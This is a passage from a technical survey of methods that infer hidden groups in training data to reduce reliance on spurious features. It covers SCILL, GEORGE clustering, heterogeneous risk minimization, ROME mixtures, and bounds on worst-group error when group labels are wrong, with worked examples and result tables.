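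Splitting Colored MNIST by whether color matches the label meets both criteria, because the dataset has one spurious feature with two values and its labels are equally common. Language data are less regular. In MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the ratio of the two labels was 2.87 in one of EIIL's inferred groups and 0.17 in the other.

Chen and colleagues designed SCILL to meet both criteria. It sorts the examples by the first model's predicted probability and keeps splitting them into groups until that probability no longer helps to predict the label within a group. It then weights the examples so that the labels have the same proportions in every group. In the example with the color and the patch, an ideal first model would produce four groups, one for each combination of the two cues. Neither cue would help to predict the label within a group,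 because neither varies there. The proof that SCILL removes all reliance on spurious features assumes that the first model uses only those features and uses them optimally.

The researchers tested this on digits with a spurious color and a spurious patch, where shape alone allows at most about 75% accuracy. All methods except ERM use the IRM penalty. The columns differ in the data used to choose the settings.

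| Method | Settings chosen on data like the training set | Settings chosen on data like the test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| True majority and minority examples as the two groups | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL with the true spurious features | 61.1% | 70.2% |

The most important result is in the third row, where even a perfect division into majority and minority examples does no better than the one EIIL infers. The problem is therefore having only two groups, and a more accurate first model would not fix it.

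The gains are smaller on natural language. The models train on MNLI, where sentence pairs with many words in common are usually labeled "entailment", and the test uses HANS, a dataset where this shortcut fails. With settings chosen on data like the training set, ERM scores 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. Balancing the labels within EIIL's existing groups gives 63.9%, and SCILL without its weights gives 64.3%, which suggests that both criteria matter.

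A practitioner can check label balance by counting the labels in each inferred group. Falsity exposure is harder to check, because it refers to all the spurious features in the data, including any that nobody has thought of.

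## Inferring training groups by clustering and mixture models

Methods that use a model's mistakes to find a minority group work only if the model has learned the spurious feature and not yet the stable one. Other methods assume that examples from one context resemble each other. If these examples lie close together in some representation of the data, a clustering algorithm can find them. If they share one relation between input and label, several predictors, one per context, fit the data better than a single predictor.

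### Clustering a network's features

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE, which works in four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the class labels.
2. Take each training example's activations in the last layer before the output and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster these features separately within each class.
4. Train a new network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

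GEORGE also assigns the validation examples to clusters and keeps the version of the final network that does best on its worst cluster, so it needs no group labels.

There is a simple reason to expect the features to contain the groups. A network's prediction depends only on its features, so if two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. More precisely, let $A$ be the set of feature values that the network assigns to the correct class, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the feature distributions of the two groups. Then

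$$|P_1(A)-P_2(A)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2),$$

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A gap of 30 points in accuracy therefore requires a distance of at least 0.3. That guarantees some separation, but not two distinct clusters.

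Sohoni and colleagues compared the clusters with annotated groups. In the table, "runs" is the share of training runs in which some cluster met or exceeded both percentages to the right.

| Group | Share of its class | Runs | Share of the cluster that belongs to the group | Share of the group inside the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 (UMNIST) | 1.2% | 80% | 54% | 74% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 100% | 19% | 91% |
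| Landbird on water | 5% | 100% | 33% | 93% |
| Benign lesion, no colored patch (ISIC) | 48% | 100% | 99% | 59% |
| Blond man (CelebA) | 6% | 100% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond man, pretrained features | 6% | 100% | 93% | 68% |

Most of each group ends up in one cluster, but that cluster often contains far more examples from other groups. Based on the figures for blond men, the cluster containing most of them would hold more than a third of all blond people. Even so, group DRO on the clusters raises worst-group accuracy by about 13 points over ERM on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On ISIC, GEORGE did no better than ERM.

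The last row replaces the ERM network's features with those of BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large collection of photographs. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA then rises from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to that of group DRO with the true groups. On the other three datasets, the ERM features worked better. This may be because an ERM network mainly keeps information that helps it predict the label. The background is very useful for predicting the label in Waterbirds, but gender is little help in predicting hair color, so the CelebA network may represent gender less clearly.

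Clustering can also reveal groups that nobody was looking for. In 70% of the runs on ISIC, GEORGE divided the benign lesions without a patch into two clusters. At least 77% of the images in one of them showed lesions that had required a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The ERM model's area under the ROC curve is 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign images are limited to these harder cases.

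Estimating the loss in a group does not require certainty about who belongs to it. If $p(x\mid c)$ is the distribution of inputs in group $c$ and $p(x\mid y)$ the distribution in its whole class, we can weight each example of the class by

$$w(x,c)=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid y)}.$$

The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the group's loss, even if the groups overlap. Sohoni and colleagues use this to prove that, when each group has its own Gaussian distribution in a known feature space, the amount of data needed grows at the same rate for training on estimated groups as for training on the true ones. Their experiments use ordinary clusters and learned features, so the theorem does not cover them.

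### A harmless difference that hides a small group

Clustering algorithms separate data by large differences, which need not be the ones that affect the loss. Suppose a class has 1,000 images. Half are dark and half are bright, and 5% of each half have an unusual background. Two images that differ only in brightness, or only in whether the background is unusual, are a distance of 1 apart in the feature space. At either brightness, the classifier errs on 2% of images with the usual background and 40% of images with an unusual one.

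The k-means algorithm chooses clusters that minimize the sum of squared distances between the examples and their cluster centers. If a share $p$ of $n$ examples lies a distance $d$ from the rest along some direction, that direction contributes $np(1-p)d^2$ to the sum. Brightness contributes 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 and background 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5. Splitting the examples along a direction removes its contribution.

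| Split into two clusters | Remaining sum of squares | Error in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| By brightness | 47.5 | 3.9% and 3.9% |
| By background | 250 | 2% and 40% |

k-means therefore splits by brightness. Group DRO then sees two groups with the same error and has nothing to correct, although the classifier fails on 40% of a group that is perfectly separable. The backgrounds would have to be about 2.3 times as far apart as the brightness levels before k-means preferred them, simply because the group is small.

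### Clustering by the relation between input and label

Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) groups examples by how the label depends on the input. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, designed it for tables of data in which each column is either invariant or spurious. Each cluster $j$ has its own predictor $f_j$, and an example fits the cluster well if that predictor comes close to its label:

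$$h_j(\psi,y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-f_j(\psi))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\psi$ contains the columns that HRM currently classifies as spurious. If $q_j$ is the share of examples in cluster $j$, an example belongs to cluster $j$ with probability $q_jh_j/\sum_k q_kh_k$. HRM fits the clusters by expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between computing these probabilities and refitting each predictor with the examples weighted by them.

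The clusters serve as environments for invariant learning. HRM learns a mask over the columns, keeping those that predict the label well and penalizing differences in the loss gradient between environments. The columns that the mask rejects become the new $\psi$, and HRM clusters the data again. In the first round, $\psi$ contains every column.

The repetition matters because predictors that can all rely on the same stable column look alike, which makes the clusters hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how much the spurious relation changes, the predictors of different environments are at least as far apart without the stable columns as with them.

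They tested this in two simulations. In the selection experiment, 95% of the training data come from an environment where a spurious variable correlates with the label, and 5% come from one where the correlation is reversed. In the reverse-causation experiment, the label causes the spurious variables, with a different amount of noise in each environment. The table gives the highest prediction error in any test environment.

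| Method | True environments given | Selection | Reverse causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 0.608 | 0.689 |
| EIIL | No | 0.613 | 1.884 |
| HRM, one round only | No | 0.577 | 1.430 |
| HRM | No | 0.465 | 0.321 |
| IRM | Yes | 0.472 | 0.392 |

A single round is barely better than ERM in one experiment and much worse in the other, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the alternation. HRM also beats IRM, which is given the recorded environments. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the recorded environments are too coarse. In two sets of photographs, cats are on water and dogs are on grass 90% of the time, but the photographer's signature appears with cats in one set and with dogs in the other. Comparing the sets shows that the signature is spurious, but not that the background is. Splitting each set into its usual and unusual photographs shows that both are.

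HRM still infers its environments from inputs and labels alone, so the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues applies unless further assumptions hold. For numerical labels, the assumed bell curve around each predictor is one such assumption, and two crossing lines with little noise are easy to tell from one line with a lot of noise. A yes-or-no label carries much less information. If red images have the label 1 with probability 0.8 in one context and 0.9 in another, an equal mix of the two shows only a rate of 0.85, just as tossing many coins once each shows only their average bias.

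GEORGE and HRM respond to different kinds of context:

| Difference between contexts | GEORGE | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs look different, but the relation to the label and the loss are the same (brightness) | May split on it | Has no reason to split on it |
| One kind of input is rare, with the usual relation to the label (the digit 8) | Can find it if its features are distinct | Cannot detect it |
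| A spurious feature changes its relation to the label | Can find it within a class if the network represents the feature | Can find it if the feature is a column of the table |
| The same inputs lead to different outcomes (house prices in two periods) | Cannot detect it if the features are also the same within each class | Can find it if the predictors differ enough |

HRM cannot handle photographs, because no pixel is invariant or spurious by itself. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) moves the procedure into a feature space derived from a neural network's gradients. This takes a lot of computation. When Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) ran the kernelized method on Colored MNIST for *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, they used only 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. The method's worst-case accuracy was 58.0%, with a standard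 deviation of 11.5 points between runs.

### Image style and competing predictors

In many image datasets, the context is a background, a texture or a type of camera. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, therefore cluster images by style. Their method, GramClust, computes a Gram matrix for each image from a layer of a briefly trained network. The matrix records how strongly each pair of the layer's features occurs together, regardless of where in the image. Programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting also use Gram matrices. GramClust runs k-means on the matrices from all classes together, then combines each cluster with the class labels to form groups.

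With the best layer, the clusters match the annotated background for 93% of the Waterbirds validation images. Worst-group accuracy without group labels is 85.3% on Waterbirds and 80.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.9% and 85.7% for group DRO with the true groups in the same study. Roburin and colleagues suspect that the annotations lowered group DRO's accuracy somewhat on Waterbirds, since some "land" backgrounds show a lot of water and some "water" backgrounds are mostly vegetation. On CelebA, replacing the full matrices with simpler style statistics, the mean and variance of each feature, lowers the score from 77.9% to 69.8% under the same training settings.

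EDNIL, a method by Huang and colleagues, replaces HRM's clusters with a single network that has several output heads, one for each inferred environment. Each example goes to the head that predicts its label best, and training makes the heads more specialized. Without further constraints, the heads could divide the examples by label, with one always predicting 0 and another always 1. EDNIL therefore penalizes any dependence between environment and label. It also trains an invariant model alongside the network and discourages splits that make this model's loss differ between environments.

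Both restrictions help. In a census task where the link between income and demographic group reverses at test time, EDNIL scores 77.5%. Without the feedback from the invariant model, it scores 72.5%. Without the penalty on label dependence, it scores 41.3%, which is about the same as ERM. On Colored MNIST, it reaches 75.2%, equal to IRM with an ideal split. The experiments do not include the reversed version of Colored MNIST, where color is stable. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy is 78.6%, between ERM at 72.8% and IRM at 83.2%.

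### ROME: a mixture with a worst-group objective

An organization may be allowed to use people's sex, race and age to find out whom its model serves badly, but not as direct inputs for predicting outcomes. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ROME, a method for this situation. Each person has ordinary features $A$, sensitive attributes $S$ and a numerical outcome $Y$. ROME assumes that the population contains $G$ latent groups and is designed to keep the worst-group risk low, with squared error as the loss. It has a linear and a neural version.

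The linear version has one model for membership and one for outcomes:

$$P(z=j\mid S)=\frac{\exp(\gamma_j^\top S)}{\sum_k\exp(\gamma_k^\top S)},\qquad Y\mid z=j\ \sim\ \mathcal N(\omega_j^\top X,\sigma^2).$$

Here $z$ is the latent group, and $X$ contains the ordinary features along with any sensitive attributes that the rules allow. The fitting has three steps:

1. *Update the memberships.* Multiply each person's membership probabilities by how well each group's model predicts that person's outcome, then rescale them to sum to 1. If $S$ gives someone a 30% chance of belonging to group 1, the outcome is 2, and the two groups' models predict 1.5 and 0, the chance rises to about 74% (with $\sigma=1$).
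2. *Update the models.* Refit the parameters $\gamma_j$ and $\omega_j$ with everyone weighted by these probabilities, but move only halfway from the old values to the new ones, or less if that does not improve the likelihood. Repeat both updates until the parameters settle.
3. *Combine the groups' models.* Choose weights $v_j$ that sum to 1 and minimize the average squared prediction of $\sum_j v_j\,\omega_j^\top X$. Everyone receives this one combined prediction.

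Minimizing the size of the prediction removes what the groups disagree on. Suppose one group's model predicts $x_1+x_2$ and the other's predicts $x_1-x_2$, where the two features are unrelated and equally variable. The best weights are one half each, so $x_2$, which has opposite effects in the two groups, cancels out and the combined prediction is $x_1$. A further setting limits how far the weights can move from being equal, which makes the result less cautious.

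In simulations with four groups and 8,000 people, this procedure had a worst-group error of 32.59, 11% lower than the 36.56 from a single regression for everyone. The simulated data followed ROME's assumptions, and half of the initial group assignments were correct. On real datasets, without such a start, the procedure sometimes failed to converge or found nearly the same model for every group.

The neural version uses a *mixture of experts*. A gating network turns the sensitive attributes, or all the features, into weights $w_{ij}$ for person $i$ and group $j$. Each group has an expert network that sees only $A$, and the prediction $\hat Y_i$ is the weighted average of the experts' outputs. Training minimizes

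$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{avg}}+\alpha\max_j L_j,\qquad L_j=\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i\in I_j}w_{ij}(Y_i-\hat Y_i)^2,$$

where $I_j$ contains the people in the batch whose weight for group $j$ exceeds 0.1. The main experiments use $\alpha=0.05$.

The group loss divides by the number of people instead of their total weight, so it understates the loss of a group whose membership is uncertain. If everyone in one group has a squared error of 10 and a weight of 0.2, the group's loss is 2. A second group with squared errors of 4 and weights of 0.8 has a loss of 3.2, so training treats the second group as the worst.

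Nobody knows the true latent groups in real data, so the researchers audited ROME on groups they defined by sensitive attributes. The attributes were sex and age quartile for law students' grades, the share of Hispanic residents and of young people for crime rates, and race for incomes. The table shows the mean squared error in the worst audit group.

| Method | Use of sensitive attributes | Law school | Crime | Income |
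|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Direct | 0.8184 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | Direct | 0.8233 | 0.0286 | 0.0048 |
| Ordinary network | None | 0.8300 | 0.0326 | 0.0053 |
| Fair regression | Audit groups, in training only | 0.8269 | 0.0298 | 0.0053 |
| ROME, gate sees $S$ | Gate only | 0.8144 | 0.0287 | 0.0047 |
| ROME, gate sees $A$ and $S$ | Gate only | 0.8127 | 0.0271 | 0.0049 |

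ROME had a lower worst-group error than fair regression, even though it never received the audit groups as labels and fair regression limits the loss in exactly those groups. The better version of ROME had an error about 2% lower for law school, 9% lower for crime and 11% lower for income. With other definitions of the audit groups, at least one version of ROME still had a lower worst-group error.

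However, ROME's gate takes as input the attributes that define the audit groups, so these groups are not entirely new to it. The gate also lets sensitive attributes influence the prediction, while fair regression cannot use them after training. In the income data, $S$ includes age and education, which help predict anyone's income, and the ordinary network with direct access to them has the lowest error on this dataset. Part of ROME's lead over fair regression may therefore come from this extra information. The objective also seems to help, since raising $\alpha$ from zero generally lowered the worst-group error on all three datasets.

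### Choosing the number of clusters

With too few clusters, a small group shares a cluster with a large one, and its loss barely affects the cluster's average. In the brightness example, adding a third cluster would solve this, because k-means would give the 50 images with unusual backgrounds their own cluster. But suppose the images also vary in contrast, following a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the contrast is more than about a third of the distance between the backgrounds, k-means reduces its sum of squares more by cutting one of the large clusters in half than by separating the 50 images. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often failed in this way in practice, missing small groups even when they were well separated.

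Too many clusters make the losses unreliable. Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of examples everywhere, and we divide 1,000 examples at random into 40 clusters of 25. There is a 96% chance that at least one cluster has an error rate of 12% or more. Group DRO would then give extra weight to a cluster whose error rate is high only by chance. GEORGE is designed to avoid both problems. It first chooses a number of clusters that makes them compact and well separated, then divides them further and keeps only the new clusters that meet a similar standard.

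Some methods are less sensitive to the number of inferred groups. Roburin and colleagues varied it from 2 to 32 on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly and stayed above that of ERM. In EDNIL, surplus heads receive almost no examples on Colored MNIST. For ROME, tuning on held-out data over two, three and four groups selected two in four of six cases, although the law school audit alone has eight groups.

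A method that trains for invariance also needs enough examples in each environment to compare the environments. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore start with k-means and then merge the smallest cluster into its nearest neighbor until every cluster reaches a minimum size. In the brightness example, a minimum of 100 images would merge the 50 unusual ones into a large cluster, even if k-means had put them in their own cluster.

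## How errors in inferred groups affect worst-group loss and its measurement

Methods that infer groups, whether by clustering or from a model's mistakes, put some examples in the wrong group. A model can then do well on every inferred group and still fail on a true one. The size of this hidden failure depends on how much the inferred group differs from the true one and on which examples are misplaced.

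### A bound from the distance between the groups

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, study classifiers that must satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on an error rate, in every group when some group labels are wrong. They compare a true group with its inferred counterpart using the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the groups' distributions $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of examples. The misclassified examples form such a set, so the model's error rates on the two groups differ by at most this distance. If its error on the inferred group is at most 10% and the distance is 0.05, its error on the true group is at most 15%. The same bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

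We cannot calculate the distance without knowing the true group, but we may know how often the labels are wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues prove that if the true and inferred groups have equal size, the distance is at most the *misassignment rate*, the share of the true group that the inferred group leaves out. To see why, call this rate $\epsilon$. Let $C$ be the distribution of the captured examples, $M$ that of the missed ones, and $I$ that of the intruders from other groups. Because the groups have equal size, there are as many intruders as missed examples, and

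$$P=(1-\epsilon)\,C+\epsilon M,\qquad Q=(1-\epsilon)\,C+\epsilon I.$$

The captured part cancels in the difference, so $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(M,I)\le\epsilon$. We can estimate $\epsilon$ from a small sample with both true and inferred labels, or from outside statistics. For example, if we infer people's socioeconomic group from their zip code, we can use census data to find how often the inference is wrong.

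The bound can be reached. Suppose the true minority group has 500 examples. The inferred group also has 500, but 140 of them (28%) are majority examples, so it misses 140 minority examples. The model errs on 10% of the inferred group, or 50 examples. If all 50 are minority examples and the model also errs on all 140 missed ones, it makes 190 errors on the true minority group, an error rate of 38%. At the other extreme, all 50 are majority examples, the model is right on every missed example, and its error rate on the true minority group is zero.

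### When the inferred group has the wrong size

If the sizes differ, we need two numbers: the share $r$ of the true group that the inferred group captures, and the share $p$ of the inferred group that belongs to the true group. The distance is then at most $1-\min(r,p)$. If the model has error $e$ on the inferred group, placing as many errors as possible on the true group gives the exact limit

$$(1-r)+\min\!\left(r,\ \frac{e\,r}{p}\right).$$

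The table applies both formulas with an inferred-group error of 10%. The second row uses the idealized first model that Garg and colleagues use to illustrate their minority-share formula. The last two rows use the purity and capture figures of GEORGE's clusters, taken at face value.

| Inferred group | Share captured ($r$) | Purity ($p$) | Bound from the distance | Highest possible true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
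| Example with equal sizes | 72% | 72% | 38% | 38% |
| Mistakes of an idealized first model | 98% | 72% | 38% | 16% |
| GEORGE, waterbirds on land | 91% | 19% | 91% | 57% |
| GEORGE, blond men, pretrained features | 68% | 93% | 42% | 39% |

The first two groups are equally pure, but the second contains nearly the whole minority, which lowers the highest possible error from 38% to 16%. The cluster of blond men is almost pure, but it leaves out 32% of them, and the model could fail on all of those. Judging an inferred group therefore requires knowing how many minority examples it misses, as well as the share of minority examples among the model's mistakes.

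*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound. Its method compares each training image with the average features of its own class and of the other class. It then puts the half of the images that fit their own class least well in one environment and the rest in the other. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and every true group is within distance $\rho$ of one of the environments, the worst-group risk is at most $\rho$ above the higher of the two environment risks.

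The paper does not estimate $\rho$, but the group sizes give a lower limit. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and each environment contains about 2,400 images. Those 56 images can make up at most 2.3% of an environment, so the distance is at least 0.97 and the bound allows almost any error. ProME may still work well on Waterbirds, but this theorem does not explain why.

### Random mixing

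The distance treats all errors of a given size alike, although some are much more harmful than others. If chance alone decides which examples are misassigned, the missed minority examples resemble the captured ones. The inferred group's error is then a weighted average of the minority and majority errors. With 28% intruders, an inferred-group error of 10% and a majority error of 2%, the true minority error is

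$$\frac{10\%-0.28\times 2\%}{0.72}\approx 13\%,$$

far below the limit of 38%.

Random mixing does more harm when one group is much smaller than another. Suppose someone labels the backgrounds in Waterbirds and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The inferred group of waterbirds on land then contains 50 of the 56 true members, along with 106 waterbirds that are on water. If the model errs on 40% of waterbirds on land and 4% of those on water, its error on the inferred group is about 16%. That is still the higher error of the two waterbird groups, but the gap shrinks from 36 points to about 11. Group DRO would raise the weight of all 156 images equally, so two thirds of the extra weight would go to birds on their usual background.

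### Systematic omission

A classifier that assigns groups may make most of its mistakes in one region of the feature space. Duppala, Luque and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*, note that this can happen where training data were scarce, and that such mistakes do not behave like random noise. For example, the classifier might miss every waterbird in a bamboo forest but find those in a broadleaf forest. The error on the birds it finds then reveals little about the error on those it misses, and the worst case in the bound becomes realistic.

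Omission is sometimes less harmful. JTT misses the minority examples that its first model classifies correctly. The final model may also classify many of these correctly, since it trains on them too and its training more strongly favors learning the birds' shapes.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* includes an experiment in which one group is missing from training. It uses a version of Colored MNIST with two labels and two colors, whose combinations form four groups. In one setting, all four groups occur in training, and color indicates the label for 90% of the images. In the other, the groups make up 50%, 0%, 10% and 40% of the training images, so color still indicates the label for 90% of them, but every exception has the same label. The test set includes all four groups in both settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

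| Method | All four groups in training | One minority group absent |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| Resampling to balance the training data | 70.8% | 16.3% |
| Group DRO | 72.7% | 44.1% |
| SCER | 73.0% | 59.6% |

SCER, the paper's own method, adds a penalty to group DRO. The penalty measures how a network's average features differ between colors among images with the same label, and discourages the classifier from relying on that difference. One label still occurs in both colors, so SCER can use that label's images to estimate how color affects the features. This may be why its performance drops less than that of the other methods that had done well. Resampling cannot draw the absent group more often because there are no images of it in the training data.

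The experiment only partly models mistaken inference. When a grouping overlooks a minority, the minority's images stay in the training data, so the model can still learn from them, although they get no extra weight.

### Merged and split groups

When one inferred group contains two true groups, its error is the average of their errors, weighted by size. A true group that makes up a share $s$ of an inferred group with error $e$ can have an error as high as $e/s$. For example, a true group that makes up 5% of an inferred group with 4% error could have an error of 80%. Group DRO can raise the weight of the whole inferred group, but not change the relative weights of the two true groups inside it.

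Splitting has the opposite effect on the score. Suppose a method divides a true group into two equal inferred groups that contain nothing else, with errors of 4% and 16%. The true group's error is their average, 10%. With such a split, the worst inferred error can overstate the true group's error but cannot understate it. The distance bound does not reflect this, because each half is at distance 0.5 from the whole group, so the bound allows the true error to be 50 points higher than the inferred error.

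Splitting a group is therefore safer than merging groups if the aim is to avoid hiding a failure, as long as the pieces are not so small that their error rates are mostly noise. But after a split, group DRO can put more weight on a difficult piece of one group at the expense of another group that performs worse overall.

### Experiments with deliberately corrupted groups

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested what happens when group labels are wrong at known rates. Their first task uses 48,842 records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups are white, black and other. In each group, the classifier must identify at least the share of high earners that it identifies overall, minus a small allowance. The second task uses 30,000 credit card records from Taiwan to predict default. Its groups are three levels of education, and a further constraint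 limits false alarms.

The researchers moved a random 10% to 50% of the examples to other groups, also chosen at random. They trained classifiers to satisfy the constraints on the corrupted groups and tested them on the true groups. As the corruption increased, this naive approach violated the constraints on the true groups more, although it still satisfied them on the corrupted groups. Its overall error hardly changed, so the violations did not show up in either its accuracy or its results on the corrupted groups.

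With the true groups, the constraints were easy to satisfy. The census classifier's error rose only from 14.5% to 14.6%, and it went from violating a constraint by as much as 2.3 percentage points to satisfying every constraint by at least 4.7 points. On the credit data, the error stayed at 18.0%. Because an accurate classifier could satisfy the constraints, the naive approach failed because of the wrong group labels.

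These experiments cover only random corruption, and they measure constraint violations instead of worst-group accuracy. Constraint violations do not show whether a group's error is high in absolute terms. For example, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has no violation, because it misses every high earner in every group.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization* comes closer to the usual setting by training on groups that EIIL inferred. On Colored MNIST, these groups matched the true majority and minority groups for more than 95% of the images. Average test accuracy was 58.5% with IRM, 68.2% with group DRO and 72.6% with SCER. All three methods used the same inferred groups, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the groups are bad. The paper attributes group DRO's lower score to greater sensitivity to wrong environments, but the 4.4-point gap between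 group DRO and SCER is smaller than either method's standard deviation (7.0 and 5.5 points, respectively).

### Protection against every group within the distance

If we know that an inferred group may be wrong, we can require the model to do well on every group that it might represent. The first method of Wang, Guo and colleagues applies each constraint to all distributions within a distance $\gamma_j$ of inferred group $j$, whose distribution is $\hat P_j$:

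$$\min_\theta f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{Q\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat P_j)\le\gamma_j}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[h(\theta,X,Y)]\le 0\quad\text{for every } j.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f$ is the average loss, and $h$ measures the constraint violation on one example. The maximum covers only distributions over examples that can occur in the data. If $\gamma_j$ is at least the true distance, any model that meets these conditions also satisfies the constraints on the true groups.

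Taking the maximum raises the loss sharply when the loss is the plain error rate. At a distance of 0.28, 28% of the probability can be moved from examples that the model classifies correctly to examples that it gets wrong. As long as the model makes at least one mistake somewhere in the data, its worst-case error is the inferred-group error plus 28 points, so no imperfect model can meet a limit of 20%. If every group has the same $\gamma$, the same 28 points are added for every imperfect model, so they do not help in choosing between two of them.

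In the experiments, this method satisfied the true constraints on average at every level of corruption, but it had a higher overall error than the naive approach. The theory only partly explains why the constraints were satisfied, because moving random examples to random groups makes small groups grow, which breaks the assumption of equal sizes. If three groups made up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data and 20% of the examples moved, each small group would grow to 17% of the data, and fewer than half of its members would truly belong to it. Its distance from the true group could then be about 0.53, although the misassignment rate is 0.2.

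### Protection based on the composition of the groups

The second method of Wang, Guo and colleagues uses more detailed information. It needs a sample with both true and inferred group labels, but not necessarily inputs or class labels. From this sample, it estimates how many members of each true group are in each inferred group. It then considers only assignments of examples to true groups that match these estimates.

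Formally, $w(j\mid\hat y,y,k)$ is the possible share of true group $j$ among examples with prediction $\hat y$, label $y$ and inferred group $k$. The shares must average to the estimated composition:

$$\sum_{\hat y,y} w(j\mid\hat y,y,k)\,P(\hat y,y\mid k)=P(G=j\mid\hat G=k),$$

where $G$ is the true group and $\hat G$ the inferred one. For a fixed model, a linear program finds the shares that make the violation largest.

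The following invented example shows why this can help. Of 10,000 examples, 500 belong to the true minority, and an annotated sample has shown how the minority is spread over three inferred groups.

| Inferred group | Examples | True minority members | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 360 | 50 |
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 7,500 | 40 | 170 |

If we know only that the minority has 500 examples, all 240 errors could belong to it, so its error rate could be as high as 48%. The distance between group A and the minority lowers this limit to 38%. The composition of all three groups lowers it to 22%, because at most 110 errors can belong to the minority: 50 in A, 20 in B and 40 in C, which has only 40 minority members.

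The inferred groups don't have to resemble the true ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues give the example of using country of residence to infer the language a person speaks at home. But the composition estimated from the annotated sample must also apply to the main data, and the experiments do not test cases where it doesn't.

Training is harder than checking a fixed model, because the possible assignments change with the model's predictions. One algorithm provably comes close to the best solution, but it relies on an ideal optimizer and returns a random mixture of models. The practical version alternates between the linear program and an ordinary training step, and has no such guarantee. In the experiments, it satisfied the true constraints on average and had a lower overall error than the distance method.

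### Training on the worst fraction of examples

Both methods start from an inferred group. Wang, Guo and colleagues describe a 2018 approach by Hashimoto and colleagues that instead assumes nothing is known about group membership and uses distributionally robust optimization to protect the worst-off group. A simple version minimizes the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. No group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than these examples, even if nobody has thought of that group.

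For the plain error rate, the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data is the overall error divided by $\alpha$, capped at 100%. Of the two classifiers from the first section, one errs on 2% of a group with 95% of the data and 40% of a group with 5%, while the other errs on 5% of both groups. With $\alpha=5\%$, the first has a worst-fraction error of 3.9/5, or 78%, and the second has 5/5, or 100%. The criterion therefore ranks the first classifier as better because its average error is lower, even though its worst-group error is eight times as high.

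In practice, training uses a smoother loss that gives confident mistakes more weight, so it can produce a different model from ERM. But the method still cannot distinguish minority examples from difficult or mislabeled ones. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the 5% of examples with the highest loss could all be mislabeled. In Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, training on the hardest fraction of examples did much worse than JTT.

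### Whether the protection is too conservative

One objection to these methods is that they sacrifice accuracy to prepare for very unlikely groupings. Wang, Guo and colleagues accept this objection for their distance method, noting that the misassignment rate can be a loose bound on the distance and that this method usually had a higher error than the composition-based one. Both methods lost more accuracy relative to the naive approach as the researchers corrupted more labels.

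Less protection may be enough if the group labels are wrong in a simple way. Wang, Guo and colleagues cite a result by Lamy and colleagues that, with only two groups, one can train on the noisy groups with a stricter fairness limit. They also cite a result by Mozannar and colleagues that fairness on the noisy groups is the same as fairness on the true groups if the predictions are independent of the group attribute. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature usually violates that condition.

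A more general response replaces the worst case with estimates of each example's probability of belonging to each group. Training can then satisfy the constraints on average over the possible groupings. Duppala and colleagues object that a constraint can hold on average yet fail for every possible grouping. Suppose ten people each have a 50% probability of belonging to a group, so the expected number of members is five. If they all come from the same village and the village determines the group, the true number is either zero or ten.

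Duppala and colleagues study clustering in which each cluster must contain roughly the same proportion of every group as the whole dataset. For each group, a decision maker states how many members may have been left out and how many outsiders may have been included. The clustering must then satisfy the constraint under every group assignment that these numbers allow. In one example, four points with uncertain membership in two groups have 12 possible assignments, or 16 when more errors are permitted. The decision maker can choose larger numbers for more protection, but this can lead to worse clusters. The method makes no assumption about where the errors lie, which is useful when they are concentrated in one region.

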